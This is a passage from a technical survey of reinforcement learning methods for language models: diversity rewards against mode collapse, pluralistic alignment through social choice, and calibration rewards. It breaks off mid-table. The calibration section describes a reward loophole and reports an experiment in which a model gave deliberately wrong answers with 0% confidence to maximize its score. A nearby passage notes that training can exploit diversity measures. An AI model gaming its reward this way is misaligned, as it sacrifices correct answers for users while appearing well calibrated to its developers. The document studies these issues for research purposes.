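The even target applies to texts, so a good idea that can be worded in many ways gets more probability than one that can be worded in few. Long answers can also differ enormously in probability. If a good answer's log-probability is 200 below the anchor's, its bonus at $\beta=0.01$ is 2, twice the usual gap between a right and a wrong answer. The method therefore depends heavily on the threshold to keep out long, odd answers that aren't good.

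In the simplest experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to answer 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned a reward of 1. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number, usually the one the starting model preferred. Many of the MARA runs stayed close to an even split. The formula for the best policy doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs. It keeps the starting model's odds, which would look like complete collapse only if they were already extreme, so something in the training process must have made the odds more uneven.

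The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. When a chat model was trained on creative questions, its count of distinct answers was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA, and 4.62 with MARA and the forward penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the gain to 4.62 is much larger than the noise. Diversity measured by embeddings did not improve. The two MARA versions scored 1.45 and 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, against 1.32 for GRPO. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more good ones than the standard method, but the two were about equal on broader measures of chemical variety.

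### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead of its end point. They imagine a policy that holds one adjustable number for each answer, its logit, and gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training follows the gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow. The odds between two answers $i$ and $j$ then change at the rate

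$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the policy's average reward. The probabilities appear on the right because the policy samples common answers more often, and each sample contributes to the update. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains on the other. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even among equally good answers, whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or optimizer.

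The paper's own equation implies slower divergence than the exponential divergence described in its abstract. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the odds between answers never change. A more likely answer gains on an equally good one only while some worse answer remains. For example, A might start at 40%, B at 20% and gibberish C at 40%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Solving the equations shows that the odds of A to B rise from 2 to 1 at the start to 8 to 1 by the time C has fallen to 1%, and to 23 to 1 when C is at 0.1%. The odds grow without limit, as the paper predicts, but only about as fast as the square root of the training time, because the advantages shrink as C disappears.

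The outcome also depends on the optimizer. Under the multiplicative updates described earlier, each answer's probability grows by a factor that depends only on its reward. A and B have the same reward, so their odds stay at 2 to 1 even as C's probability goes to zero. Training a neural network follows neither rule exactly. It also uses small samples, and an update from a group that contains A but not B reinforces only A. This sampling noise could account for the collapsed runs in the experiment with 1 and 2.

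A positive KL penalty also changes the conclusion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the single best policy under the penalty does too. This rules out complete collapse, but an answer's probability can still be so low, such as 1 in 22,000, that a user would almost never see it.

If there is no penalty and the rewards differ even slightly, both kinds of update converge on a single answer. If the rewards are equal, maximizing expected reward does not push the answers back toward equal probability, so any imbalance that training introduces tends to stay.

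### Paying more for rare answers

A reward pulls the odds back toward even only if it rises as an answer becomes rarer. Maximizing entropy gives such a reward. The first variation of entropy over texts is $-\log\pi(y)$, as before. For entropy over kinds, we sum the probabilities of all texts of kind $k$ to get $\nu(k)$, and each of those texts earns $-\log\nu(k)$. Mohri and colleagues' game between a policy and a target leads to the same reward.

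Sinha and colleagues use the reciprocal itself. Their method, inverse probability scaling, replaces each reward by

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{p(o)},$$

where $o$ is an outcome, such as a final answer, and $p(o)$ is its current probability. The training program treats $p(o)$ as a constant during each update. This is also a first variation, though of a different goal, $\sum_o r(o)\log p(o)$. For rewards that are never negative, that goal is concave and is highest when each probability is proportional to the reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to exactly this distribution.

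The starting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Their entropy rewards are 0.92, 1.61 and 0.92, so C, which is gibberish, earns as much as A because it is equally common. Inverse probability scaling instead gives them rewards of 2.5, 5 and 0, and training ends with A and B at 50% each and no gibberish. If B were only half as good as A, A would end at two thirds and B at one third.

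The practical version, IPS-GRPO, replaces $p(o)$ with the outcome's frequency in a GRPO group, subject to a minimum value so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards. The method works only if outcomes repeat within a group. If all 16 answers in a group are different, each has a frequency of 1/16 and every reward grows by the same factor. GRPO removes that factor when it standardizes the group, so the result is ordinary GRPO. For stories or essays, someone would have to sort the answers into broad kinds first.

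Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles where exact sorting is possible. The puzzles have many valid solutions, and a program can list them all. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions found in samples from a trained 4-billion-parameter model. FlowRL is an earlier method that also targets a reward-based distribution.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
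| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical formulas that fit some data | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These large differences hold over five random seeds, but the results are sensitive to the settings. On the causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the minimum frequency, with no clear pattern. The table shows the best combination.

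A smaller test shows the difference between varying the text and varying the kind of answer. In a grid with two equally rewarded goals, 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to the other. Entropy over paths is highest when the policy takes all 42 paths equally often, which means it reaches the first goal five times as often as the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus favored the first goal even more, reaching it nearly every time, while IPS-GRPO with the same bonus reached both about equally often.

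The results on molecules should be read with more caution. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 good molecules with IPS-GRPO and only 1 with the standard method. GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same standard method on a task with the same name and threshold, and found more than 5,000. Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 evaluations, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GX-Chen and colleagues had their first 100 good molecules after about 1,400. Some other difference in setup probably held back the standard method in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

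### Matching a target within the group

Another approach compares the policy directly with a target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which does this within each GRPO group. For a group of answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$, the target gives each answer a share proportional to $\exp(r(y_i)/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the target favors high rewards. DMPO also computes the policy's own share for each answer from the answer's average log-probability per token. It then adds the squared differences between the target's shares and the policy's shares to the usual GRPO loss.

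If A and B both earn 1 and the policy finds A more likely, DMPO's extra term lowers A's probability and raises B's. GRPO alone makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. But DMPO compares average log-probability per token, so it can treat two answers as equally likely when their actual probabilities differ greatly. If A has 10 tokens, B has 20, and both average −0.5 per token, DMPO treats them as balanced, although the policy produces A about 150 times as often. Without the averaging, the longer answer would nearly always be treated as too unlikely. And since the target covers only the sampled answers, the term does not directly raise the probability of a kind of answer that is never sampled.

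Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimization problems, such as planning short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. Solution quality, relative to a near-optimal solver, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2%. These gains are consistent with their explanation that the policy keeps exploring for longer, but the scores measure quality and are only indirect evidence of variety.

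They blame the collapse on the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this explanation too simple, since a flexible policy reaches the same target with either direction of the KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows when the direction does matter. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, every distribution over correct answers has the same expected reward. A KL penalty breaks the tie. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The filtered model keeps all the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions, so a 9-to-1 preference between two of them remains.

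Real networks may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, in which case training selects among imperfect policies. Dymetman gives an example with five answers, of which the first three are correct. The reference model gives the five answers 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25% of the time, so the filtered model gives the correct ones 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One candidate policy almost copies the filtered model but is wrong 7% of the time. Another gives a single correct answer 88% of the time and is wrong only 2% of the time. The concentrated policy scores better on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, as calculated from his formula for comparing two policies. Developers who lower $\beta$ to get more correct answers can therefore lose variety, even though the ideal policy at that $\beta$ would have kept it.

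The forward KL from the filtered model $p_*$ to the policy avoids this trade. Minimizing it means maximizing $\sum_y p_*(y)\log\pi(y)$, whose first variation is $p_*(y)/\pi(y)$. This is again an inverse-probability reward, with the filtered model's probabilities in place of the rewards, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability of a correct answer approaches zero. The reverse KL can't be used with this target, because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer positive probability. Other divergences lie between the forward and reverse KL, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have largely overlooked them as a way to prevent the loss of diversity.

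### Can training exploit a diversity measure?

Like a reward model, a diversity measure only approximates human judgment, so adding one to the training goal gives the model a second measure to exploit.

Diversity measures sometimes fail to track what people care about, even when nobody trains on them. When Olmo 3's Think version wrote stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that diversity had greatly increased. Embedding measures can also mislead. In a pilot for his census, Parikh found that one such measure rated Ernie 4.5 the most unusual model because of its wordiness and formatting. When Ernie 4.5 had to answer in one word, it never gave an answer that no other model gave.

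Schaeffer and colleagues produced a similar gap just by prompting models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. An embedding measure of each model's variety rose by 66%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but the labeling model also failed to classify many more of the answers, so some of the apparent variety may have come from obscure writing.

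The risk is smallest when a program can sort the answers into kinds exactly. In HypoSpace, "y and x" counts as the same formula as "x and y", and invalid formulas get no credit, so the only way to cover more kinds is to find more solutions. Entropy over a fixed list of kinds also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of kinds. Strange formatting can still increase an embedding distance, however, and no program can sort creative writing exactly. For such tasks, developers can limit the reward for variety to answers that pass a quality threshold, as MARA does, and check the result with a measure that was not used in training.

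Anyone optimizing for diversity also has to decide how much variety to aim for, since more is not always better. Poets have long compared time to a river, so a model that often uses the metaphor may just write as people do. Comparing its answers with newly collected human answers would help to show whether it does. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting human answers to three prompts but set the answers aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

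## Reflecting a population with different views

When people disagree on a question, their answers can show how much variety to aim for in a model's answers. If 60% of a country supports a policy and 40% opposes it, a developer might want the model to support it in 60% of its answers and oppose it in 40%. But there are other ways to respect disagreement, and ordinary rewards can express some of them.

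### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three properties that people may mean when they call a model pluralistic.

- Overton pluralism: a single answer presents all the reasonable views. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.)
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a particular point of view when someone asks it to.
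- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Overton pluralism is a property of one answer, so a program can score it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) uses GRPO to train a model on such a score. The program compares the views in an answer with a reference list of views for that question. The reward rises with the share of the list that the answer covers, and with the share of the answer's views that differ from one another. Each view in the answer can match only one view on the list, so a vague sentence can't earn credit for several.

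One test scored answers on how well they covered the views in reference lists. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 27.2 out of 100 when the prompt asked for many views. After training, it scored 46.7 without that request in the prompt. The lists came from language models, with some human review, so a high score means the answers agree with the lists, but not necessarily with what a survey would find.

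Steerable pluralism also fits an ordinary reward. The requested view becomes part of the prompt, and the program scores how faithfully the answer reflects it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as steerable pluralism in which the requested view is one user's values. An ordinary reward is not enough when the request names a group whose members disagree, because a single answer can't show whether the model's answers match the proportions of views in the group.

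Suppose distributional pluralism requires a policy to answer X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. A policy that answers X 50% of the time and one that answers X 70% of the time both miss by ten points, but an even mixture of the two hits the target. The goal therefore fails the mixing test, and no fixed reward makes the 60–40 policy the only optimal policy, as with any target that mixes answers.

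### A population that splits 60 to 40

Suppose that 60% of people hold view X, 40% hold view Y, and the model doesn't know who is asking. Let its agreement score be the probability that a randomly chosen person shares the view in its answer. If the model answers X with probability $p$, the score is $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$. Three rules for choosing $p$ give different policies:

| Rule | How often the model answers X | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, X's supporters | Agreement, Y's supporters |
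| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximize average agreement | 100% | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Match the population | 60% | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Maximize the worse-off group's agreement | 50% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximizing average agreement satisfies the most people. With two answers, X and Y, it is majority rule, and utilitarians would endorse it if everyone had the same amount at stake. Developers also get roughly this result by default. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training on human comparisons implicitly applies a voting rule, even when the designers mean to stay neutral. The rule is the Borda count, which gives an answer a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. But if Y is the minority answer, its supporters get nothing, even if they make up 49.9% of the population. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object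 that a tiny shift in opinion near a tie flips the policy from always choosing X to always choosing Y.

Matching the population avoids this jump and gives every group some weight. It amounts to picking a person at random and answering as they would, which social choice theorists call a random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues defend a version of it, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey. But the rule never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first. Suppose everyone rates their own view at 1, the opposing view at 0, and a third answer, Z, at 0.9. Always answering Z would give everyone 0.9, but a model that matches first choices would never choose it.

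The last rule, max-min, does choose Z. It protects minorities that the other rules would sacrifice or mostly ignore. The best-known similar idea in philosophy is John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, though Rawls meant this for the basic institutions of a society, not for single decisions. Max-min's weakness is that it ignores group size. If X had 99% support, max-min would still split the answers evenly, and average agreement would be 0.50 instead of 0.99.

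A steerable model that knew each user's view could score 1 for everyone, so the choice among these rules matters only when the model can't tell who is asking or shouldn't just repeat the user's opinion.

### Only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Give each group its own reward, and let $J_1,\dots,J_k$ be a policy's expected rewards for the $k$ groups. Skalse and Abate prove, as their Theorem 1, that if a single reward ranks policies as some combination of these does, then a weighted sum of the groups' rewards,

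$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,r_i(x,y),$$

also ranks them that way, for some weights $w_i$.

To see why, suppose there is only one prompt and the goal depends on a policy only through the groups' expected rewards $J_1,\dots,J_k$. Two policies that give every group the same expected reward are then equally good under this goal, so the single reward must also have the same expected value for both. Since this expected value is linear in the policy's probabilities, as is each $J_i$, linear algebra implies that it is a weighted sum of the $J_i$ plus a constant.

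As a corollary, no single reward ranks policies as max-min does unless one group does at least as badly as every other group under every policy, in which case the others never affect the minimum. In the 60–40 example, each group does worse than the other under some policy, so the exception doesn't apply. Always choosing X and always choosing Y both give a minimum of 0, while an even mixture gives 0.5.

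Developers can still optimize max-min with a changing reward. In the game between a policy and a reward, the opponent chooses the groups' weights, giving more to whichever group is worse off. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a method that turns max-min and other nonlinear combinations into a series of ordinary weighted-sum problems.

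### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian may see no loss here. If justice requires a weighted sum, then a single reward can express everything that justice requires.

Skalse and Abate point out that their theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members rank gambles by average utility, each using its own utility function, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever every member does, none of the weights needs to be negative. Skalse and Abate had to prove their version separately because policies in a given environment can produce only some gambles, and the number of possible histories may be infinite.

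Anyone who prefers max-min to every weighted sum must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's conditions, and the natural choice is independence for the group. Harsanyi also argued from impartiality. If you had to choose a rule for the 60–40 population with an equal chance of being anyone in it, always X would give you a 60% chance of hearing your own view, compared with 50% for an even split. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but denied that the people in it could rely on such probabilities, which is partly why he reached a different conclusion.

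The best-known objection, from the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, concerns fair chances. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the first person. An equally weighted sum gives both options the same value. A utilitarian can answer that being denied a fair chance is a harm and belongs in the description of the outcome. This answer may save the ethical theory, but it doesn't help someone training a language model, because the reward would then have to depend on how the model chose its answer, which the text of the answer doesn't show.

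Weighted sums also depend on how much the question matters to each person relative to other people, which developers rarely know. If Y's supporters care twice as much as X's, Y is worth $0.4\times2=0.8$ to the population and X only 0.6, so the best policy always answers Y. Comparisons between answers show which one a person prefers, but not how much they care. Max-min also needs this information. Matching first choices has the advantage of not needing it.

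### Matching survey answers

When a developer has survey data, the simplest way to match a population is supervised training on its answers. The usual loss is the average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over answers $y$ drawn from the population's distribution $p$, and

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)+\text{the entropy of }p.$$

The entropy of $p$ doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the forward KL divergence, which is zero only when $\pi=p$. In the 60–40 example, the loss is 0.67 for a model that answers X 60% of the time and 1.85 for one that answers X 99% of the time. Each training example contains only one answer, but its score, $\log\pi(y)$, depends on the current policy. The impossibility proofs are for fixed rewards, so they don't apply here.

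Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more text from the target population, or directly on survey results, though they are unsure how well training on survey results would carry over to new questions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this in *Demographic Pluralism* using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answer frequencies from many countries. In 57% of its country–question pairs, no option has more than 60% support. They fine-tuned four models on 730 of the questions, using an earlier method that minimizes a KL divergence, and tested them on 1,191 others.

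Wu and colleagues also propose a method that needs no survey answers or training. For a given question and country, a language model picks relevant traits from age and gender, education, religion and ethnicity. A program combines the traits into groups, and a language model writes several perspectives for each group. The model under test then answers the question from each perspective, and the program averages its probabilities for each answer option.

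The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and actual answers on the 1,191 test questions. Lower is better, and 0 means the distributions are identical. For scale, the distance between a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split is 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the base of the logarithm.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming only the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
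| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Modeling demographic groups | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Fine-tuning produced both the best and the worst result, so training with the right loss doesn't guarantee good predictions on new questions. The demographic method was more consistent, but its errors were still large.

Most of the method's advantage seems to come from representing disagreement within groups. In a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B and countries with detailed survey records, the distance for individual groups was 0.27 with several perspectives per group and 0.38 with one. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, even though the method is supposed to mirror a population. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for larger groups, which helps explain this result. The population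 shares are also rough. If 30% of a country is over 60 and 20% belongs to some religion, the method assumes that 6% is both, even if the religion's members are mostly old.

### Keeping a mix of views while maximizing a reward

Developers also train chat models on a reward to make them helpful. This training can turn a modest majority for one answer into near unanimity.

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' rewards. If 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, X's reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than Y's. With a reference model that gives X and Y equally often and a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, the best policy answers X 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it answers X 98% of the time. A fixed reward plus a KL penalty can therefore match a population, but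 only if the penalty and the reference model happen to be right.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied one-sided training using questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. When the labels favored one side on 75% of the training questions, the reward model scored that side's answer higher on 92% to 100% of them.

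They then trained language models toward one side, and the models soon chose it on nearly all new questions, as intended. More surprisingly, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. With direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, this ability fell below 25% at a penalty strength of 0.05 but stayed above 80% at a strength of 2.

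The models had mostly stopped recognizing which answer matched the requested view. After a little training on that recognition task alone, Llama 3.1 could again be steered to either side on 95% of questions, up from almost none. By default, it still chose its trained side 90% of the time. Some of the recovery may come from practice on similar wording, because the recognition prompts resemble the steering prompts. A model can have a one-sided default and still be steerable, so developers need to test its default and its steerability separately.

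To control the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target $q$ for how often each view should appear. Let $\nu_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the policy's answer expresses view $s$. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the new penalty. They prove that the best policy gives the views in proportions

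$$\nu^*(s)\;\propto\;\nu_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\,q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)},$$

where $\nu_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the distribution of views under the best policy without the new penalty. Among answers that express the same view, the relative probabilities don't change, so the reward still favors the better-written ones.

In the earlier example of collapse, the reference probabilities are equal, the reward gap is 0.1 in favor of X, and $\beta=0.01$, so a model trained the ordinary way almost never answers Y. With a 60–40 target and $\kappa=1$, the model answers X 62% of the time. A reward gap of 1 would raise this to 80%, so a strong reward can still move the model well away from the target.

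Training replaces each answer's reward $r$ with $r+\kappa\log(q(s)/\nu_\pi(s))$ and recomputes it as the policy changes. If the target is 60% X and 40% Y, and the model currently answers X 90% of the time, then with $\kappa=1$ the reward for X falls by 0.41 and that for Y rises by 1.39. A language model judges which view each answer takes, on a seven-point scale, and the program keeps a running count of these views over roughly the last 256 answers.

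That count pools answers to different questions. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, even though everyone who asked a given question would hear the same view. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural because the mix across many requests is what matters in deployment. That seems right for a broad value such as individualism, but wrong for a single contested policy, where half the population might never hear its own position.

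They tested the method in two runs. In each, they rewarded one side of a cultural difference and set a target distribution for another difference. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the targets were artificial, the same judge scored the answers in training and in the final test, and the comparison is with the starting model rather than a model trained on the reward alone.

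### Learning the mix from comparisons

Often the only data are comparisons between pairs of answers, with no record of who made them. These aren't enough to determine how many people like each answer best. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers in the order X, Y, Z and the other half in the order Z, Y, X. Every pair then ties 50–50, just as it would in a population where all six possible orders were equally common. But Y is nobody's favorite in the first population, and it is the favorite of a third of the second.

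*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims only to reproduce the comparisons. It trains a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the rewards that prefer one of them equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 60–40 population, a reward with weight 0.6 that prefers X and a reward with weight 0.4 that prefers Y are together perfectly calibrated. A single reward has to prefer either X or Y, and preferring X gives a squared error of $0.4^2=0.16$.

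Developers then train a separate policy on each reward. A program can show users an answer from every policy, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

The set can be small. If we sampled 25 people at random and used their own rewards, the share preferring X would have a variance of at most $0.25/25=0.01$, so some set of 25 rewards has an average squared error no higher than that. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each on the remaining errors. On four datasets with several raters per comparison, two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward could achieve, and the gains leveled off at about six.

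That comparison uses only each reward's preferred answer. A Bradley–Terry reward model also gives probabilities, so a single one could assign 60% to X. The stronger argument for a set of rewards is that a policy trained hard on the single reward would still always answer X. Halpern and colleagues ranked 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts with every reward model and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train policies to test this argument.

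Some rewards in the set could represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the result is weak for divided populations. In one of their datasets, the average majority is only 63%, so even the best reward disagrees with 37% of individual judgments. The theorem limits the total weight only of rewards that disagree more than twice as often as the best one, which here means more than 74% of the time.

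Kim and colleagues instead construct a single policy from the comparisons. For each answer, they find the rival that does best against it. If 70% of people prefer that rival, at most 30% can have the answer as their favorite. The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit. For two answers with a 60–40 split, the limits are 60% and 40%, so the policy matches the population exactly. In the example where every pair ties, all three limits are 50%, so each answer gets a probability of one third. If half the population ranks X first and nobody ranks Y first, X gets a third instead of its fair share of half, and Y also gets a third.

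The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with 40% of the population can't push its favorite above 70% this way. But no method can guarantee every group some representation and also always choose an answer that beats every rival by majority vote. In the 60–40 case, the second requirement means always answering X.

Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. With ordinary preference training, people preferred the recommended movie to a random one 78% of the time, but some groups' favorites had no chance of being recommended. With the proportional policy, that rate fell to 60%, but every group's favorite got at least 49% of its fair share, on average over repeated runs.

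The results for language models are more modest. In a test with expert and non-expert preferences, the worst-served group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under direct preference optimization. In a test with preferences about style, the worst-served group got 50%, compared with 38%. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the answers in both tests, which adds noise to the measurements.

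### When a proportional answer is the wrong one

Every method in this family needs a population to reflect, and a general chatbot has no obvious one. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem and add that for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Methods that learn from comparisons reflect the raters who made them. If the raters split 60–40 and the public splits 40–60, a perfectly calibrated set of rewards reproduces the raters' split. Survey data make the choice of population more explicit, but someone still has to choose between, say, a country's adults and the model's users.

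A model that matched a population exactly would also repeat its falsehoods and prejudices in proportion to their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the target to reasonable answers. If 54% of people hold X, 36% hold Y and 10% believe something false, dropping the false belief makes the target 60% X and 40% Y. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and that can't be determined from survey frequencies.

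Whether a model should reflect the population's views also depends on the use. Wu and colleagues mention vaccination, where attitudes vary even though the medical evidence is clear. A health agency predicting how people will respond to a campaign needs the model to express false beliefs as often as people hold them, while a parent asking whether a vaccine is safe needs the correct answer every time. Wu and colleagues warn that estimates like theirs shouldn't replace surveys or consultation, and that their method can reproduce stereotypes or filter out real minority groups as implausible.

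Even when all the views are reasonable, a random draw often serves a single user badly. Someone who asks about a disputed policy and receives the case for Y has no way of knowing that most people hold X, or that another user heard the opposite. Always answering X isn't clearly better, because a million users would then hear the same side. For contested issues, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer is often safer than mirroring the population, though the framing of a neutral answer can hide a bias of its own. (Showing the user several answers is another option.)

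An answer can also present both views and say how common each one is, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. This turns much of the distributional goal into a property of a single answer. If a survey found 60% support for X, a program can subtract the squared error of the stated share from the reward. The penalty is 0 for an answer that says 60% and 0.04 for one that says 80%. The survey result doesn't change with the policy, so this is a fixed reward.

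## Calibration: when confidence matches accuracy

A program can use a survey to check the claim that 60% of people support X. It can't check a model's stated 70% confidence in a factual answer the same way, because the answer is either right or wrong, and that one result doesn't show whether 70% was a good figure.

People use "calibration" for three different goals. Suppose a model's evidence makes answer X 70% likely to be true and answer Y 30% likely.

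- Honest stated confidence: the model states the chance that its answer is right. It may always answer X, as long as it states 70%.
- Matching frequencies: the model answers X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time.
- Low calibration error: over a large set of questions, confidence and accuracy agree.

Expected reward can produce honest stated confidence, but matching frequencies and low calibration error need something more.

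The usual measure of agreement over many questions is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bands by confidence, often ten, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$. If a model states 90% on 60 questions and gets 45 right, and states 50% on 40 questions and gets 22 right, the gaps are 15 and 5 points. The ECE is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$.

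### Rewarding an honest number

The squared-error reward described earlier gives $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $1-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. For any given answer, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. But if this is the only reward in training, a model can get the maximum of 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence, while a model that is right 70% of the time and honestly states 70% averages 0.79.

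Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for being right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average is

$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p=0.7$ of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.40. The penalty $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$. A model that reports $c=p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence now earns nothing. Because the reward function is fixed and scores each answer separately, this goal can be written as ordinary expected reward.

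The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it brings the loophole back. Suppose a right answer earns $1+\log c$ and a wrong one earns $\log(1-c)$. An honest model then averages 0.09 when its chance of being right is 70%, and −0.19 when it is 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by giving one whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. The squared-error penalty never exceeds 1, so the reward for a right answer can offset it, but the logarithmic penalty for a right answer given with low confidence has no limit.

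Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and no right answers. The model trained with squared error was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

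In their main experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

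| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
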